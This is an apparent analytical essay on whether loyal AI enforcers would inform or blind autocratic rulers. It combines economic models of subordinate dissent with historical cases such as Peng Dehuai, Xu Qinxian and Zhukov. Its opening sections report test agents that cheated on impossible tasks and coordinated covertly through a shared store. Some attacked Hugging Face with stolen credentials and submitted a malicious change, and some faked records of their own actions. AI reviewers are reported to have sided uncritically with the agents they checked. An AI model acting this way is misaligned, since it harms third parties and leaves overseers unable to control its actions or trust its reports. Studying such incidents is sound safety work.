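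OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was to work alone and break into a target program through one specified flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found they could leave notes for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how the test would be scored. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using this message board before the attack quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they had identified the attack as outside their assigned task.

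Some of this may not have been drift, because the agents had sought a passing score from the start, though by forbidden means. But many also began working for one another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A ruler would see that as a change in whom his machines obeyed. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents, which could explain this, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

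About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The agreement of 700 agents was therefore far from being 700 independent judgments. But most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the message board. Fresh copies that had not read its messages might well have rejected the attack, and a regime that followed the advice in *AGI and Lock-in* would have consulted some of them.

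OpenAI had, in effect, already tried a reset, which removed the agents' messages but left the models just as inclined to write new ones. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage, which prompted a security investigation. Two days later OpenAI switched to a clean store, erasing the messages on the old one. New test runs began on the evening of 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again.

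The investigation also showed how hard it is to use AI systems to check each other. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse about 1,300 agents' records. These copies often uncritically took the side of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-looking description. The copy that analysed this did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second copy, asked to review the episode, said the first might have exaggerated how worrying it was. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but could not rule it out.

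### Would machines built for one master do better?

Nobody designed these systems to be loyal to one person. Arike and colleagues tested goals given to a model in written instructions, and they note that goals acquired in training might behave differently. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from an experimental model in a test with many impossible tasks. A ruler's engineers would train loyalty into the machines, test for it above all else, and refuse to deploy any model that failed. Newer models also stayed steady in the investment test, which suggests that some kinds of drift are becoming rarer.

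A ruler could settle for much less than the millions of years of stability that *AGI and Lock-in* considers. The paper suggests that a regime might start with enough stability for a few decades and improve on it later. If a serious shared fault had a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 3 per cent. A ruler who fears a coup by ambitious generals might accept either risk.

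However, nobody knows whether engineers could reach such figures, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that even a leading company can fail to keep its models within limits. Testing might catch some faults in time. If a company's internal tests showed that a new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, the company could shelve it and keep selling its older models while it worked on the problem. But a ruler who had dismissed his soldiers would find it much harder to take his machines out of service.

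Building machines to serve a single ruler would not remove the difficulty either. A loyal machine has to stay within its orders and attack only what the ruler tells it to attack. The agents in the Hugging Face case did not stay within their instructions, and they would have been no safer if those instructions had come from a president.

Veitch (2025), a legal theorist in Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that machine loyalty "will, in human terms, be no loyalty at all". He says authoritarian states depend on fear of punishment and on virtues such as loyalty, sacrifice and honour. AI agents can only simulate these virtues, and courts cannot try or jail the agents. He predicts that authoritarian regimes will find that their efforts to align AI have limits.

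Veitch's argument is conceptual, not experimental. A ruler may not care whether his machines feel loyalty, provided they behave as if they did. AI agents also respond to some incentives. The agents in OpenAI's test went to great lengths because their reasoning treated disqualification as something to avoid. Veitch is more persuasive about what happens once loyalty fails. A soldier who has stopped believing in the ruler may still obey for the pay, from fear of prison or out of attachment to his comrades. A machine whose engineered loyalty has failed has none of these reasons to obey. The ruler can switch it off or retrain it, which is more than he can do with a soldier, but only if he finds out that something is wrong.

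### If drift is rare but silent

Rare failures can do more harm than frequent ones if they last longer. In a hypothetical case, a ruler's soldiers become disloyal once every five years, but somebody always tells him and he fixes the problem within a month. His machines drift from loyalty only once in a century, but nobody notices for five years. Over that century, he would spend 20 months with disloyal soldiers or 60 months with disloyal machines. This comparison leaves out how much damage each failure does. Disloyal soldiers can overthrow a ruler within a month, while a machine that has drifted might only neglect part of its work.

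Frequent testing would shorten the delay. A monthly test that always caught the fault would cut it from 60 months to one at most. But Finnveden and his co-authors admit that some situations can't be tested, either because they unfold over too long a period to simulate or because a machine could tell the simulation from the real thing. A mass uprising or a disputed succession might well present both problems. A drifted machine could patrol just as a loyal one does in an ordinary week, so the ruler might not discover the difference until the kind of crisis he bought it to handle.

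A ruler could also ask his machines what they were trying to do. When Arike and colleagues asked models to state their aims at the end of a run, the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong aim, so asking would have exposed much of the drift. More capable systems may be harder to read. METR found that agents had faked some entries about their own actions in at least 96 of the records from the Hugging Face investigation. These were small trials, and the recorded reasoning that METR examined was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. Even so, a ruler could not assume that his machines' records were accurate.

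The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* avoid much of this problem because their machines are not silent. A loyal system asks for clarification when it meets a situation it does not understand, and a tester raises the alarm when it suspects that another system is corrupted. A ruler could have his machines report such problems without giving them power to stop him, but he would then rely on his enforcers' warnings to keep them loyal.

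## Do rulers decide better when their enforcers can refuse?

A ruler whose machines stayed loyal forever could still make terrible decisions, because he might not know which policy would work, or might know and prefer another. Warnings from soldiers and police help only when he doesn't know, but the prospect that they will refuse can deter him from choosing a policy he knows is worse.

Economists have studied both effects in formal models, mostly with companies in mind. These models show what must be true for refusal to improve decisions and who benefits when it does, but they cannot show what any real ruler would do.

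### Orders that somebody else has to carry out

In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2005; final version 2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar imagine a manager who chooses between two projects and a subordinate who carries out her choice. Only one project is right, and each is equally likely to be. The manager receives a signal that is right more often than not, but the subordinate never sees it. He learns how much effort the job would take and decides whether to make it. The project succeeds only if it is the right one and he makes the effort.

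The manager and her subordinate each have a favourite project. Each benefits personally if any project succeeds, and more if it is the favourite. The manager does not know which project her subordinate prefers, only how likely he is to share her preference. He never refuses openly, but he may not try very hard, which Landier and his co-authors call "passive resistance".

Suppose the manager likes project A and her signal favours B. She follows the signal if

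accuracy × chance of effort on B × her benefit from B

is at least as large as

(1 − accuracy) × chance of effort on A × her benefit from A.

If the signal is 80 per cent accurate and the ruler values a success with A five times as much as a success with B, she will order A even when the signal favours B, provided her subordinate would work equally hard on either. She will order B only if he is at least 1.25 times as likely to make an effort on it as on A. A subordinate who also prefers A therefore encourages her to ignore the evidence, while one who probably prefers B makes her more likely to follow it.

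A reluctant subordinate can also make orders more believable. A ruler who has long wanted a riverside district for a new palace might tell his soldiers to evacuate it because a flood is coming. If they think he would say so even if it weren't, they will do the job half-heartedly. But if he knows that they hate evictions and will dawdle, he has little to gain from inventing a flood, so an order to evacuate is good evidence that the water is rising. In the model, subordinates work harder on an order when they believe it is based on facts.

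The disadvantage is that a subordinate who dislikes a project puts less effort into it, even when it is the right one. Landier and colleagues conclude that the best amount of disagreement is larger when the manager knows much more than her subordinate. Applying this to government, they argue that a politically neutral agency is useful when politicians know something it does not, such as whether the public will accept a reform. When politicians know no more than the agency, for example about the chance of a terrorist attack, Landier and colleagues think that staffing it with people who share the politicians' views is better for motivation.

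In the model, the manager has all the useful information, and the subordinate never tells her anything. His resistance is purely a check that makes her act on what she already knows. This makes the model awkward to use in defense of outspoken soldiers, because a patrol usually knows more about its streets than the ruler does.

The model also measures success by the owner's payoff, not the manager's. The owner has no favourite project, wants the highest expected profit, and chooses how likely the subordinate is to disagree with the manager. The manager might prefer someone more agreeable. A ruler normally has no owner above him to choose his soldiers. The nearest equivalent is the population, which wants policies to work but has little say in who those soldiers are.

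There is some evidence from real companies. In a companion study, Landier and his co-authors found that firms performed better when more of their top executives had arrived before the chief executive and so did not owe him their jobs. They acknowledge that this does not test their theory, since there could be other explanations. For example, well-run firms may keep their executives longer.

Silent machine enforcers would remove the drawbacks of dissent along with its benefits. A machine's effort doesn't vary with the order, so a ruler who ordered an evacuation would lose nothing to poor morale and would not have to convince anyone that the flood was real. But he would have no reason, other than his own interest in success, to order an evacuation only when the river was rising.

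### A ruler who knows better

How much that matters depends on how badly the ruler wants the wrong policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that he has to feed his capital and can either seize grain from the villages (policy A) or buy it abroad (policy B). Each is equally likely to be the right policy, and he has a signal of which is right that is 80 per cent accurate. Feeding the capital is worth 100 to him. Carrying out A also ruins some landowners he detests, which is worth an extra 70 to him even if the capital goes hungry.

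When the signal is A, he orders A and expects 0.8 × 100 + 70, or 150. When it is B, he would expect 80 from ordering B but 0.2 × 100 + 70, or 90, from ordering A. With obedient enforcers he therefore orders A whatever the signal. Policy succeeds half the time, and he averages 120.

Now suppose that his soldiers also know the signal, and that when it indicates B they refuse to carry out A with some probability. If they refuse, he gets nothing. Ordering A against the signal is then worth 90 times the chance that they obey, which is less than 80 if the chance of refusal is above one in nine. He therefore orders B, although the soldiers have told him nothing new and never have to refuse. Policy now succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but his own average falls to 115.

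A ruler who hated the landowners less would follow the signal without such pressure. If the extra gain from A is 40, then when the signal favors B, ordering A brings him 60 and ordering B brings him 80. By following the signal, he averages 100. Without any signal he would always order A and average 90, so the information is worth 10 to him.

Refusal can do harm when the ruler is already willing to listen. Soldiers who dislike seizing grain might refuse one in five orders for A without knowing the signal. Their refusals still improve policy under the ruler who gains 70, because they are enough to make him order B when he should. Under the ruler who gains 40, who already listens, they only block some good orders.

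| Extra gain from A | What the enforcers do | Order when the signal says B | Policy succeeds | Ruler's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Always obey | A | 50% | 120 |
| 70 | Refuse A more than one time in nine if the signal says B | B | 80% | 115 |
| 70 | Refuse A one time in five, whatever the signal says | B | 72% | 100 |
| 40 | Always obey | B | 80% | 100 |
| 40 | Refuse A one time in five, whatever the signal says | B | 72% | 88 |

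The signal would be worth 30 to a ruler with no extra gain from A. Its value falls steadily as that gain rises, reaches zero at 60, and stays there. If machines replaced his soldiers, a ruler whose extra gain was above 60 would not notice or regret any loss of information, although his people would eat less often. A ruler whose extra gain was below 60 would miss the information if his soldiers had been supplying it.

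### When the person who carries out the order also investigates

Soldiers and police often do supply the information that rulers use. *Information Acquisition, Decision Making, and Implementation in Organizations* (Itoh and Morita, 2015) changes the model so that the subordinate both gathers the information and carries out the decision. It opens with the example of *The Godfather*. Paramount's executives did not want Marlon Brando or Al Pacino, and the director, Francis Ford Coppola, helped change their minds with screen tests. If he had agreed with them about the casting, he would have had much less reason to film the tests.

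In this version, the subordinate chooses how hard to look for a signal. If he finds one, the manager sees it too. If he finds nothing, she orders her favourite project. A subordinate who dislikes that project therefore searches harder, which Itoh and Morita call the "ignorance-avoiding effect". The manager is also more willing to follow an unwelcome signal from him, because she knows he will work hard on the project it supports. In their main numerical example, a manager with a like-minded subordinate follows an unwelcome signal only if it is right more than about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent if the subordinate disagrees with her.

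If the signal in that example is right 80 per cent of the time, the subordinate who disagrees finds it about 80 per cent of the time, and the like-minded one only about 26 per cent. The project succeeds 32 per cent of the time with the subordinate who disagrees and 27 per cent with the like-minded one. But if searching becomes six times as hard, both mostly find nothing. The manager then falls back on her favourite project, which the subordinate who disagrees does not care about, and success drops to 12 per cent with him and 23 per cent with the like-minded one.

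Here too the owner, who wants the project to succeed, would gain from disagreement when information is easy to get, but the manager would not. On the same figures, with the easier search, the manager is about 40 per cent worse off with the subordinate who disagrees, even though more of her projects succeed, because most of the successes are with the project she likes less. A ruler in her position may choose like-minded police and accept that they will find out less.

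All this assumes that the manager can see what the subordinate has found. If she has to take his word for it, a like-minded subordinate has no reason to mislead her, but one who disagrees will be tempted to slant his report towards the project he prefers. Itoh and Morita find that the ignorance-avoiding effect then disappears. They also find that a slanted report is not always bad for the owner, because when searching takes a lot of effort, it gets the subordinate a project he is willing to work on. Otherwise, the owner is less likely to benefit from disagreement. Their results still hold if the subordinate cannot fake his evidence, which suggests that a policeman who objects to a policy is most useful to a ruler when he brings evidence the ruler can check, such as the tax collector's own receipts.

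A machine has no preferences, so it would neither slant its findings to get its way nor search harder because it disliked a policy. Soldiers who hated seizing grain would have looked for signs that the policy was failing without being told to. A machine's engineers could tell it to look for those signs, but a ruler who was fond of seizing grain might never ask them to.

### Why frightened rulers prefer loyalty to competence

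So far the ruler's information has depended only on the quality of his signal, but rulers also choose their advisers. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) try to explain why dictators with large bureaucracies and expert councils still make ruinous mistakes. They call the result "degenerate autocracy". Despite the title, their theory is about how such regimes make decisions, not about war.

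In each round of the model, a ruler may face a challenger and may be vulnerable. He can take a costly precaution that always keeps him in power, or skip it and fall if he is vulnerable. A lieutenant tells him which to do. The ruler can pick a lieutenant of any competence, from one who does no better than a coin toss to one who always judges the danger correctly. He cannot see how much the challenger would pay the lieutenant to tell him falsely that he is safe.

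A more competent lieutenant betrays for less. Suppose the lieutenant sees signs of danger. If he reports them honestly, he gets his wage *w*. If he lies and the ruler falls, the challenger rewards him. If he lies and the ruler survives after all, he suffers a punishment *z*. With *q* as the chance that the ruler is vulnerable and *a* as the lieutenant's accuracy, he lies if the reward exceeds

*w* + (*w* + *z*) × (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) / (*q* × *a*).

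Suppose a lieutenant's wage is 10, the punishment for lying is 80 and there is an even chance that the ruler is vulnerable. A lieutenant who judges the ruler's vulnerability correctly 60 per cent of the time will lie only for a reward above 70, because he may well be wrong and the ruler may survive to punish him. One who is right 90 per cent of the time will lie for any reward above 20, because he is nearly sure that the ruler will fall and be unable to punish him.

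The ruler therefore has to give up some competence to get loyalty, and how much he gives up depends on what he stands to lose. Repression gives him more to lose. After each struggle for power, the winner decides whether to spare or kill the loser. Killing him makes a challenge in the next round less likely, but it also gives the winner a reputation for killing rivals, so whoever eventually defeats him will not risk leaving him alive. As Egorov put it in Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), the ruler realises that "as I get rid of more opponents, they become more dangerous to me".

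A ruler known for killing opponents cannot undo that reputation, so he loses nothing by killing the next one. With his life at stake, he picks safer but less able lieutenants, which makes bad decisions more likely. Egorov and Sonin show that a cycle in which every winner represses is always possible, because a ruler who expects his successor to kill him whatever he does has no reason to spare his opponents. Under some conditions, a pattern in which winners spare losers is also possible, and the lieutenants are then at least as competent as in the repressive cycle.

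Some evidence from outside the model supports the trade-off. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, review a study which found that the purges of China's Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite and that mediocre people replaced them. Daniel Mattingly's study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army found that when the regime's worries shifted from foreign enemies to domestic ones, it promoted more politically loyal officers and fewer with combat experience. Other evidence is mixed. A third study found that the Communist Party avoided the trade-off after Mao by rotating officials between jobs and promoting from within, but a fourth found that nepotism played a major part in promotions at the very top.

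The model applies less directly to disasters such as the invasion of Ukraine. In the model, a ruler falls because a lieutenant misreads the danger or lies about it. Egorov and Sonin say their historical examples involved no treason, only inner circles that failed to warn of likely disaster. They argue that advisers chosen for loyalty will also be poor judges of wars and harvests, where nobody is plotting against the ruler. This extension is plausible, but they don't derive it from the model.

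### Would a ruler behind loyal machines hire better advisers?

If fear makes rulers hire yes-men, removing the fear should let them hire better people. A ruler whose army could not mutiny might appoint brilliant ministers, and he could end up better informed than before, even after losing what his soldiers used to tell him. This is a serious answer to the worry that silent machines would blind him.

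Part of the model supports it. If machines cut the chance that the ruler is vulnerable from one half to one tenth, the lieutenant who is right 90 per cent of the time will no longer lie for a reward of 20. He wants more than 100 to lie, because the ruler will probably survive and punish him even when the signs look bad, so the ruler can employ him at much less risk.

But machines would also make repression more effective, which has the opposite effect. In the model, more effective repression means a higher chance that no challenger appears in the round after a purge. This makes holding power more pleasant but losing it no less terrible, so the ruler has more to lose and chooses less competent lieutenants. Egorov and Sonin prove that this happens in every equilibrium except the one without repression, where the effectiveness of repression doesn't affect lieutenants' competence. If the chances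 of losing power stay the same, more effective repression also narrows the conditions under which rulers can avoid the repressive cycle.

Which effect would be stronger depends on what the machines do for the ruler. If they only kept order between crises, he would have more to lose and would still face nearly as many threats. A lost war or a rival who gained control of the machines could still bring him down. Loyal guards would not protect him from a treacherous minister, because a lieutenant in the model betrays the ruler with a false report, which requires no soldiers.

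If the machines made the ruler completely safe, he would no longer have to fear competent people. But in Egorov and Sonin's model, the lieutenant's only task is to judge whether the ruler is in danger, and a ruler who was never in danger would not need that advice. Whether he would then hire able people to run the harvest or the railways depends on how much he cares about those things, which the model does not cover.

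The economist Mancur Olson argued that a secure ruler has reason to care about his subjects' welfare. He compared such a ruler to a bandit who settles down and gains more by letting his victims prosper than by robbing them once and moving on. Egorov and Sonin's survey argues that the record of modern dictatorships contradicts this. The longer dictators have stayed, the less their countries have gained from their rule, and Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who had more power than almost anyone, led theirs into catastrophe. The survey also cites research that used leaders' unexpected deaths to separate their influence from other causes. It found that individual leaders damaged economic growth most where they were unconstrained autocrats.

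This evidence counts against the hopeful view, but less than it first appears to, because a ruler can last a long time without being safe. Stalin ruled for decades and kept purging people he feared, so his record shows what a powerful and frightened man does. Egorov and Sonin themselves mention Francisco Franco, who appointed able people late in his rule. He brought in technocrats between 1957 and 1959, and their reforms laid the foundation for Spain's economic boom. Egorov and Sonin note that repression in Spain had fallen drastically by then, which fits their model, so Franco would be a poor precedent for a ruler who used his machines to repress more.

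Rulers can also get better advice without machines by appointing more than one lieutenant. In a variant of the model with two lieutenants, the ruler takes the precaution if both warn of danger, and a plotter has to worry about what the other lieutenant has seen and will say. Each then demands a higher reward before he will lie, so the ruler can appoint more competent people. Even so, the more the ruler has to lose, the less competent the people he picks.

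Better advisers could in principle substitute for soldiers who refuse. The ruler who gained 70 from seizing grain ignored a signal that was 80 per cent accurate, but he would follow one that was right more than 85 per cent of the time. With an adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time, policy would succeed in 90 per cent of cases, which is better than his soldiers' refusals achieved. The ruler would average 125, so he would welcome the adviser. But if advisers were right only 65 per cent of the time, even the ruler who gained 40 would ignore them and always seize the grain.

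But a ruler who gained more than 100 from ruining the landowners would order the seizure even if his adviser were always right. Soldiers could still stop him by refusing, or deter him if he expected them to refuse often enough.

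## What have rulers learned from enforcers who objected?

Soldiers' reluctance improves a ruler's decisions only if he responds to it, and rulers have often punished it instead. Even when a ruler backs down, the warning may have been worth little because he already knew what his soldiers told him.

### Peng Dehuai's letter to Mao

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The government merged farms into huge communes and sent tens of millions of people to smelt iron, many of them in small improvised furnaces. Officials reported fantastic harvests, and the state took grain from the villages on the strength of those reports. As many as 30 million people died, according to Torigian (2026), in *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?*

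Mao's defence minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, had unusually good sources. When he visited his home province of Hunan in December 1958, peasants came to him with complaints. At one county's exhibition he found that officials had swapped the harvest figures for 1957 and 1958, so that 1958 appeared to have the larger harvest. In *Memoirs of a Chinese Marshal* (Peng, 1984), he also recalls that officers and men had told him about conditions in the country, and that he had passed their reports on to Mao. Most Chinese soldiers came from villages and could hear from relatives there, a source of information that machines would not have had.

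On 14 July 1959, during a party meeting at the mountain resort of Lushan, Peng wrote Mao a private letter. It called the Leap's achievements indisputable and said that the party had already corrected most of its mistakes. It also criticised hasty construction projects, the waste of money and labour on small furnaces, and exaggeration so widespread that the leaders had struggled to find out what was happening. But the letter also exaggerated. Peng wrote that grain and cotton output had certainly risen by 30 per cent, whereas by the figures China later published, the grain harvest had grown by less than 3 per cent.

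Mao had Peng's letter copied and distributed, and on 23 July he denounced it as the programme of an anti-party group. In the same speech, *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (Mao, 1959), he advised comrades who wanted to hear only good things to listen to bad ones too. Peng lost his post and died in 1974 after years of persecution.

Mao already knew much of what Peng reported. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) describes how in late 1958 Mao had condemned the overworking of hungry peasants, knowing that it had caused epidemics and deaths. He also recognised that officials were driving the peasants so hard partly because they feared being accused of rightism. After the clash with Peng, he launched a harsh new campaign against rightists and revived the policies he had criticised. China's official death rate rose from about 12 per thousand in 1958 to 25 per thousand in 1960.

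Liu Shaoqi, then China's head of state, gave his own account of Peng's purge to a party conference in January 1962. In the translation in *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone, 1990), Liu conceded that quite a few of the things in Peng's letter were correct, but said the leadership had discussed them long before. He claimed that Mao had purged Peng for plotting to take over the party, and that Peng had said nothing at the earlier meetings. Schoenhals and Stone doubt several of Liu's accusations, and Peng's memoirs contradict the claim that he stayed silent. At a meeting in late 1958, when colleagues put the grain harvest at 450 million tons or more, Peng told them the figure was too high. Mao then suggested publishing 375 million, which was still nearly double the real harvest.

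The Lushan case counts against the view that enforcers' objections save rulers from bad policy. Mao learned little from the letter, and his anger at it seems to have made the policy worse. Li, who was at Lushan, had expected the meeting to moderate the Leap (*No Dissent*, 1999). An army of machines would not have sent a letter, and Mao might have continued to moderate the Leap.

But what Mao had learned in 1958 was out of date by 1960. The purge taught every official in China what happened to people who brought bad news, just as the famine was getting worse. Mao did not express concern about the deaths again until the spring of 1960, and even then he failed to apply the pressure needed to stop them. If he had wanted to know sooner, he would have needed to find someone brave enough to tell him. However, his own choices did more to cause the disaster than a shortage of reports did.

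### Xu Qinxian's refusal in 1989

In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing, where students had been occupying Tiananmen Square for weeks and the leadership had decided on martial law. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. On 18 May he left hospital to receive his orders at the army's regional headquarters. His superiors wanted 15,000 of his men in the city by 20 May, with weapons and at least 200 armoured vehicles.

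Historians had only fragments of the story of the general who refused to attack Tiananmen Square until November 2025, when somebody leaked six hours of film of his secret trial. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) dates the footage to 17 March 1990. Historians interviewed for The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) saw no reason to doubt that it was genuine.

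Xu's objections contained a good deal of professional advice. According to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he told his superiors that the protests were a mass political movement, to be dealt with mainly by political means. If they had to use force, the police and the paramilitary Armed Police should be enough. If his superiors insisted on the army, they should keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. In a war, he said, soldiers know where the enemy is, but in Beijing good and bad people would be mixed together. He wanted the country's leading bodies to discuss the decision properly first. Under pressure, he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, adding that he would not command the operation himself.

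China's leaders probably knew plenty about the protests already. According to The New York Review of Books, *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection of purported official documents whose authenticity is still disputed, includes police and intelligence reports from all over China. But the leaders can't have known before 18 May that the commander of the 38th Army would refuse.

Chinese leaders treated the 38th Army commander's refusal as evidence about loyalty, so they cut off his contact with his officers and replaced him. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) uses army documents and interviews to show that fears of a divided military also led party elders to mobilise a huge force. The initial plan was for 50,000 soldiers, but between 180,000 and 250,000 took part. When crowds surrounded the first convoys and argued with the soldiers for three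 days, commanders pulled the troops out and gave them more than a week of political instruction. On the night of 3 June the army went in again, firing on protesters and bystanders and killing hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. The 38th Army, under its new commander, became notorious for the bloodshed.

Xu got five years in prison. His refusal did not stop the order, which other officers carried out. He was one commander among many, whereas the army chief in Bangladesh in 2024 could speak for the whole force his prime minister relied on.

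If Xu was warning of overreach, later events did not prove him right. Colonel Wang Dong, who organised a petition by seven senior commanders against using the army, had reportedly said that the party would be committing suicide if it fired on ordinary people, but the population and the army endured the crackdown and the party stayed in power. *Xi says China needs ‘indomitable fighting spirit,’ praises Tiananmen crackdown* (Zhuang, 2026) reports that the party's leader, Xi Jinping, praised the decision in a landmark speech thirty-seven years later. A regime that regards the killings as a success will not wish it had listened to Xu. *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters* links Xi's purges of senior officers to the lesson he drew from 1989 and the Soviet collapse, that the party must keep the army under control.

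The case mostly supports the view that silent machines would only free a ruler from checks. Machines would have spared Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, both the refusal and the need to guard against more of them. The exception is Xu's advice about means. More than two weeks before the shooting, he told his superiors that field troops were the wrong tool. In a report after the crackdown, the Armed Police complained that the men had gone in short of protective equipment and non-lethal weapons, and suggested that things might have gone differently with tear gas and shields. China later built up its riot police, but nothing suggests that the regime learned this lesson from Xu.

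The leadership learned nothing from another officer's objection. Xu Feng, a division commander, heard about the killing and kept his men in the eastern suburbs. He pretended that his radio had broken while headquarters kept calling to ask where he was. He acted as a small check on his rulers by giving them false information.

### When Stalin listened

Joseph Stalin ignored one major warning from Georgy Zhukov and accepted another less than two years later. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. By his own account, Zhukov, then chief of the General Staff, urged Stalin a month later to give up Kiev before the Germans could surround the armies defending it. Stalin called this nonsense and moved him to another command. The Germans surrounded the armies in September, and the Soviet army lost more than 600,000 men killed, captured or missing in the defence of Kiev.

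In the spring of 1943, Stalin was inclined to attack first near Kursk, where the Germans were preparing an offensive. On 8 April Zhukov sent him a report advising that the army instead wait behind strong defences, destroy as many German tanks as it could, and then attack with fresh reserves. Stalin asked the commanders in the area for their opinions, and within days he provisionally accepted Zhukov's plan. He wavered in May, when one of those commanders proposed striking first, but Zhukov and other senior officers persuaded him to wait. The German attack failed in July, and by the autumn Soviet armies had reached the river Dnieper.

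Of these cases, Kursk most clearly supports the view that silence would blind a ruler. Zhukov had no power to stop Stalin, who had ordered the execution of many senior commanders a few years earlier, and the army would have attacked if Stalin had ordered it to. Stalin changed his plan because his generals persuaded him that theirs was better. He had spies to tell him about German preparations, but he needed people who had led Soviet troops to tell him what those troops could do.

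Stalin may have been readier to listen because an offensive he had backed near Kharkov in May 1942 had ended in disaster. The scene over Kiev also comes from Zhukov's memoirs, which tend to present him as right. More importantly, Zhukov and Stalin both wanted to beat the Germans and disagreed about how, and the fighting would soon have shown which of them was wrong. Peng, by contrast, had criticised a campaign on which Mao had staked his reputation, and Xu had questioned whether to use the army at all.

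### Personalist rulers and their wars

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks looked for wider patterns by comparing kinds of dictatorship. She sorted them by whether the leader and his elite were civilians or soldiers and by whether the regime was personalist. In a personalist regime, one man controls appointments and the security forces, and no party committee or group of generals can remove him. Weeks then took pairs of countries, year by year from 1946 to 1999, and compared how often each kind of government started a military dispute with the other country. Civilian regimes whose elites could hold the leader to account started disputes no more often than democracies did. Personalist regimes and military juntas started them more often.

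In her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks added that personalist rulers do worse in the wars they start and are less likely than other dictators to lose office after a defeat. This could fit either a ruler whom nobody dares to warn or one who knows the odds and gambles because he will probably survive losing. Weeks explains her results mainly by the lack of anyone who can punish the leader and by the kind of man who fights his way to the top of such a regime. The first explanation is the absence of a check, and neither requires the ruler to be ignorant.

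Erica Frantz and Natasha Ezrow put more weight on information. In *"Yes Men" and the Likelihood of Foreign Policy Mistakes Across Dictatorships* (2009), they argue that advisers speak honestly when they have some standing of their own, for example in a party or an army. Advisers who owe everything to the dictator tell him what he wants to hear, so personalist dictators make more mistakes abroad. Their argument is more relevant to the dispute about silent enforcers, but it is hard to test because researchers can rarely see what a dictator's advisers told him. Researchers can count disputes and defeats across dozens of countries, but well-informed governments lose wars too.

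These studies mostly cover ministers, party bosses and generals, so they provide little evidence about what patrols and garrisons contribute. A ruler could replace every policeman with a machine and still keep a strong party committee, or keep his human police and surround himself with flatterers.

### Armies organised to prevent coups

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) gets closer to ordinary soldiers, asking why some authoritarian armies fight better than others with similar equipment. She attributes the difference to how armies promote officers, train, delegate decisions, and share information. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, restricts large exercises, and keeps decisions at the top. He also discourages commanders from talking to one another because they could conspire.

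Talmadge tested this on North and South Vietnam, and on Iran and Iraq in their 1980–88 war. She compared units within each army and tracked changes over time. South Vietnam's army generally fought poorly, but its 1st Division, which had better leadership and training, did much better. Iraq allows a comparison over time under one dictator. After Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam Hussein relaxed some controls, promoted more capable officers and allowed serious training. In April 1988 his army retook the peninsula in less than two days.

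Saddam was as much a dictator in 1988 as in 1980, so the type of regime cannot explain the improvement. But other things had also changed, including Iran's exhaustion and Iraq's heavy use of chemical weapons. Statistical work supports the pattern in Talmadge's cases. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt compared casualties in wars between states from 1967 to 1999 and found that armies did worse against their opponents the more their governments had organised them to prevent coups.

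Both sides of the dispute can use this research. Rulers restricted training and communication because they feared their own officers. If machines could not plot, a ruler could let them exercise in large formations and share everything they detected, so he might get a better army as well as a safer one. But Talmadge includes information management among her four practices because armies fight better when bad news moves quickly and junior commanders can act on it. A machine that reported nothing unprompted would leave its commander as badly informed as a frightened officer would. Her evidence can't separate the effect of information management from those of training and promotion, because the armies she studied usually changed several practices together.

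### Yes-men

All this assumes that human enforcers report the truth they know, but often they don't. In 1959 the party secretary of Hunan told Peng how his province came to report such huge harvests. When local officials sent in their figures, their superiors replied that the figures were not final. The officials sent new ones and got the same answer. After several rounds, they understood that their superiors wanted bigger figures.

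The economist Canice Prendergast explained this behaviour in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In his model, a manager pays a worker to find something out but cannot check the answer directly, so she compares his report with her own rough impression and rewards him when the two are close. If the worker has no idea what she thinks, he reports his honest estimate, because that is also his best guess at her impression. But if he has a hint of her opinion, he does better by moving his report towards it.

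Suppose a governor believes that his province will harvest 60 tons a field, but has heard that the ruler expects 100. If he thinks the rumour and his own estimate are equally good guides to what the ruler believes, he will report 80. The ruler then takes the 80 as independent support for his optimism. Larger rewards make the governor work harder to find out the truth, but also tempt him more to adjust his report towards what he thinks the ruler believes. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to weaken the link between pay and performance, and accept less effort in exchange for more honesty.

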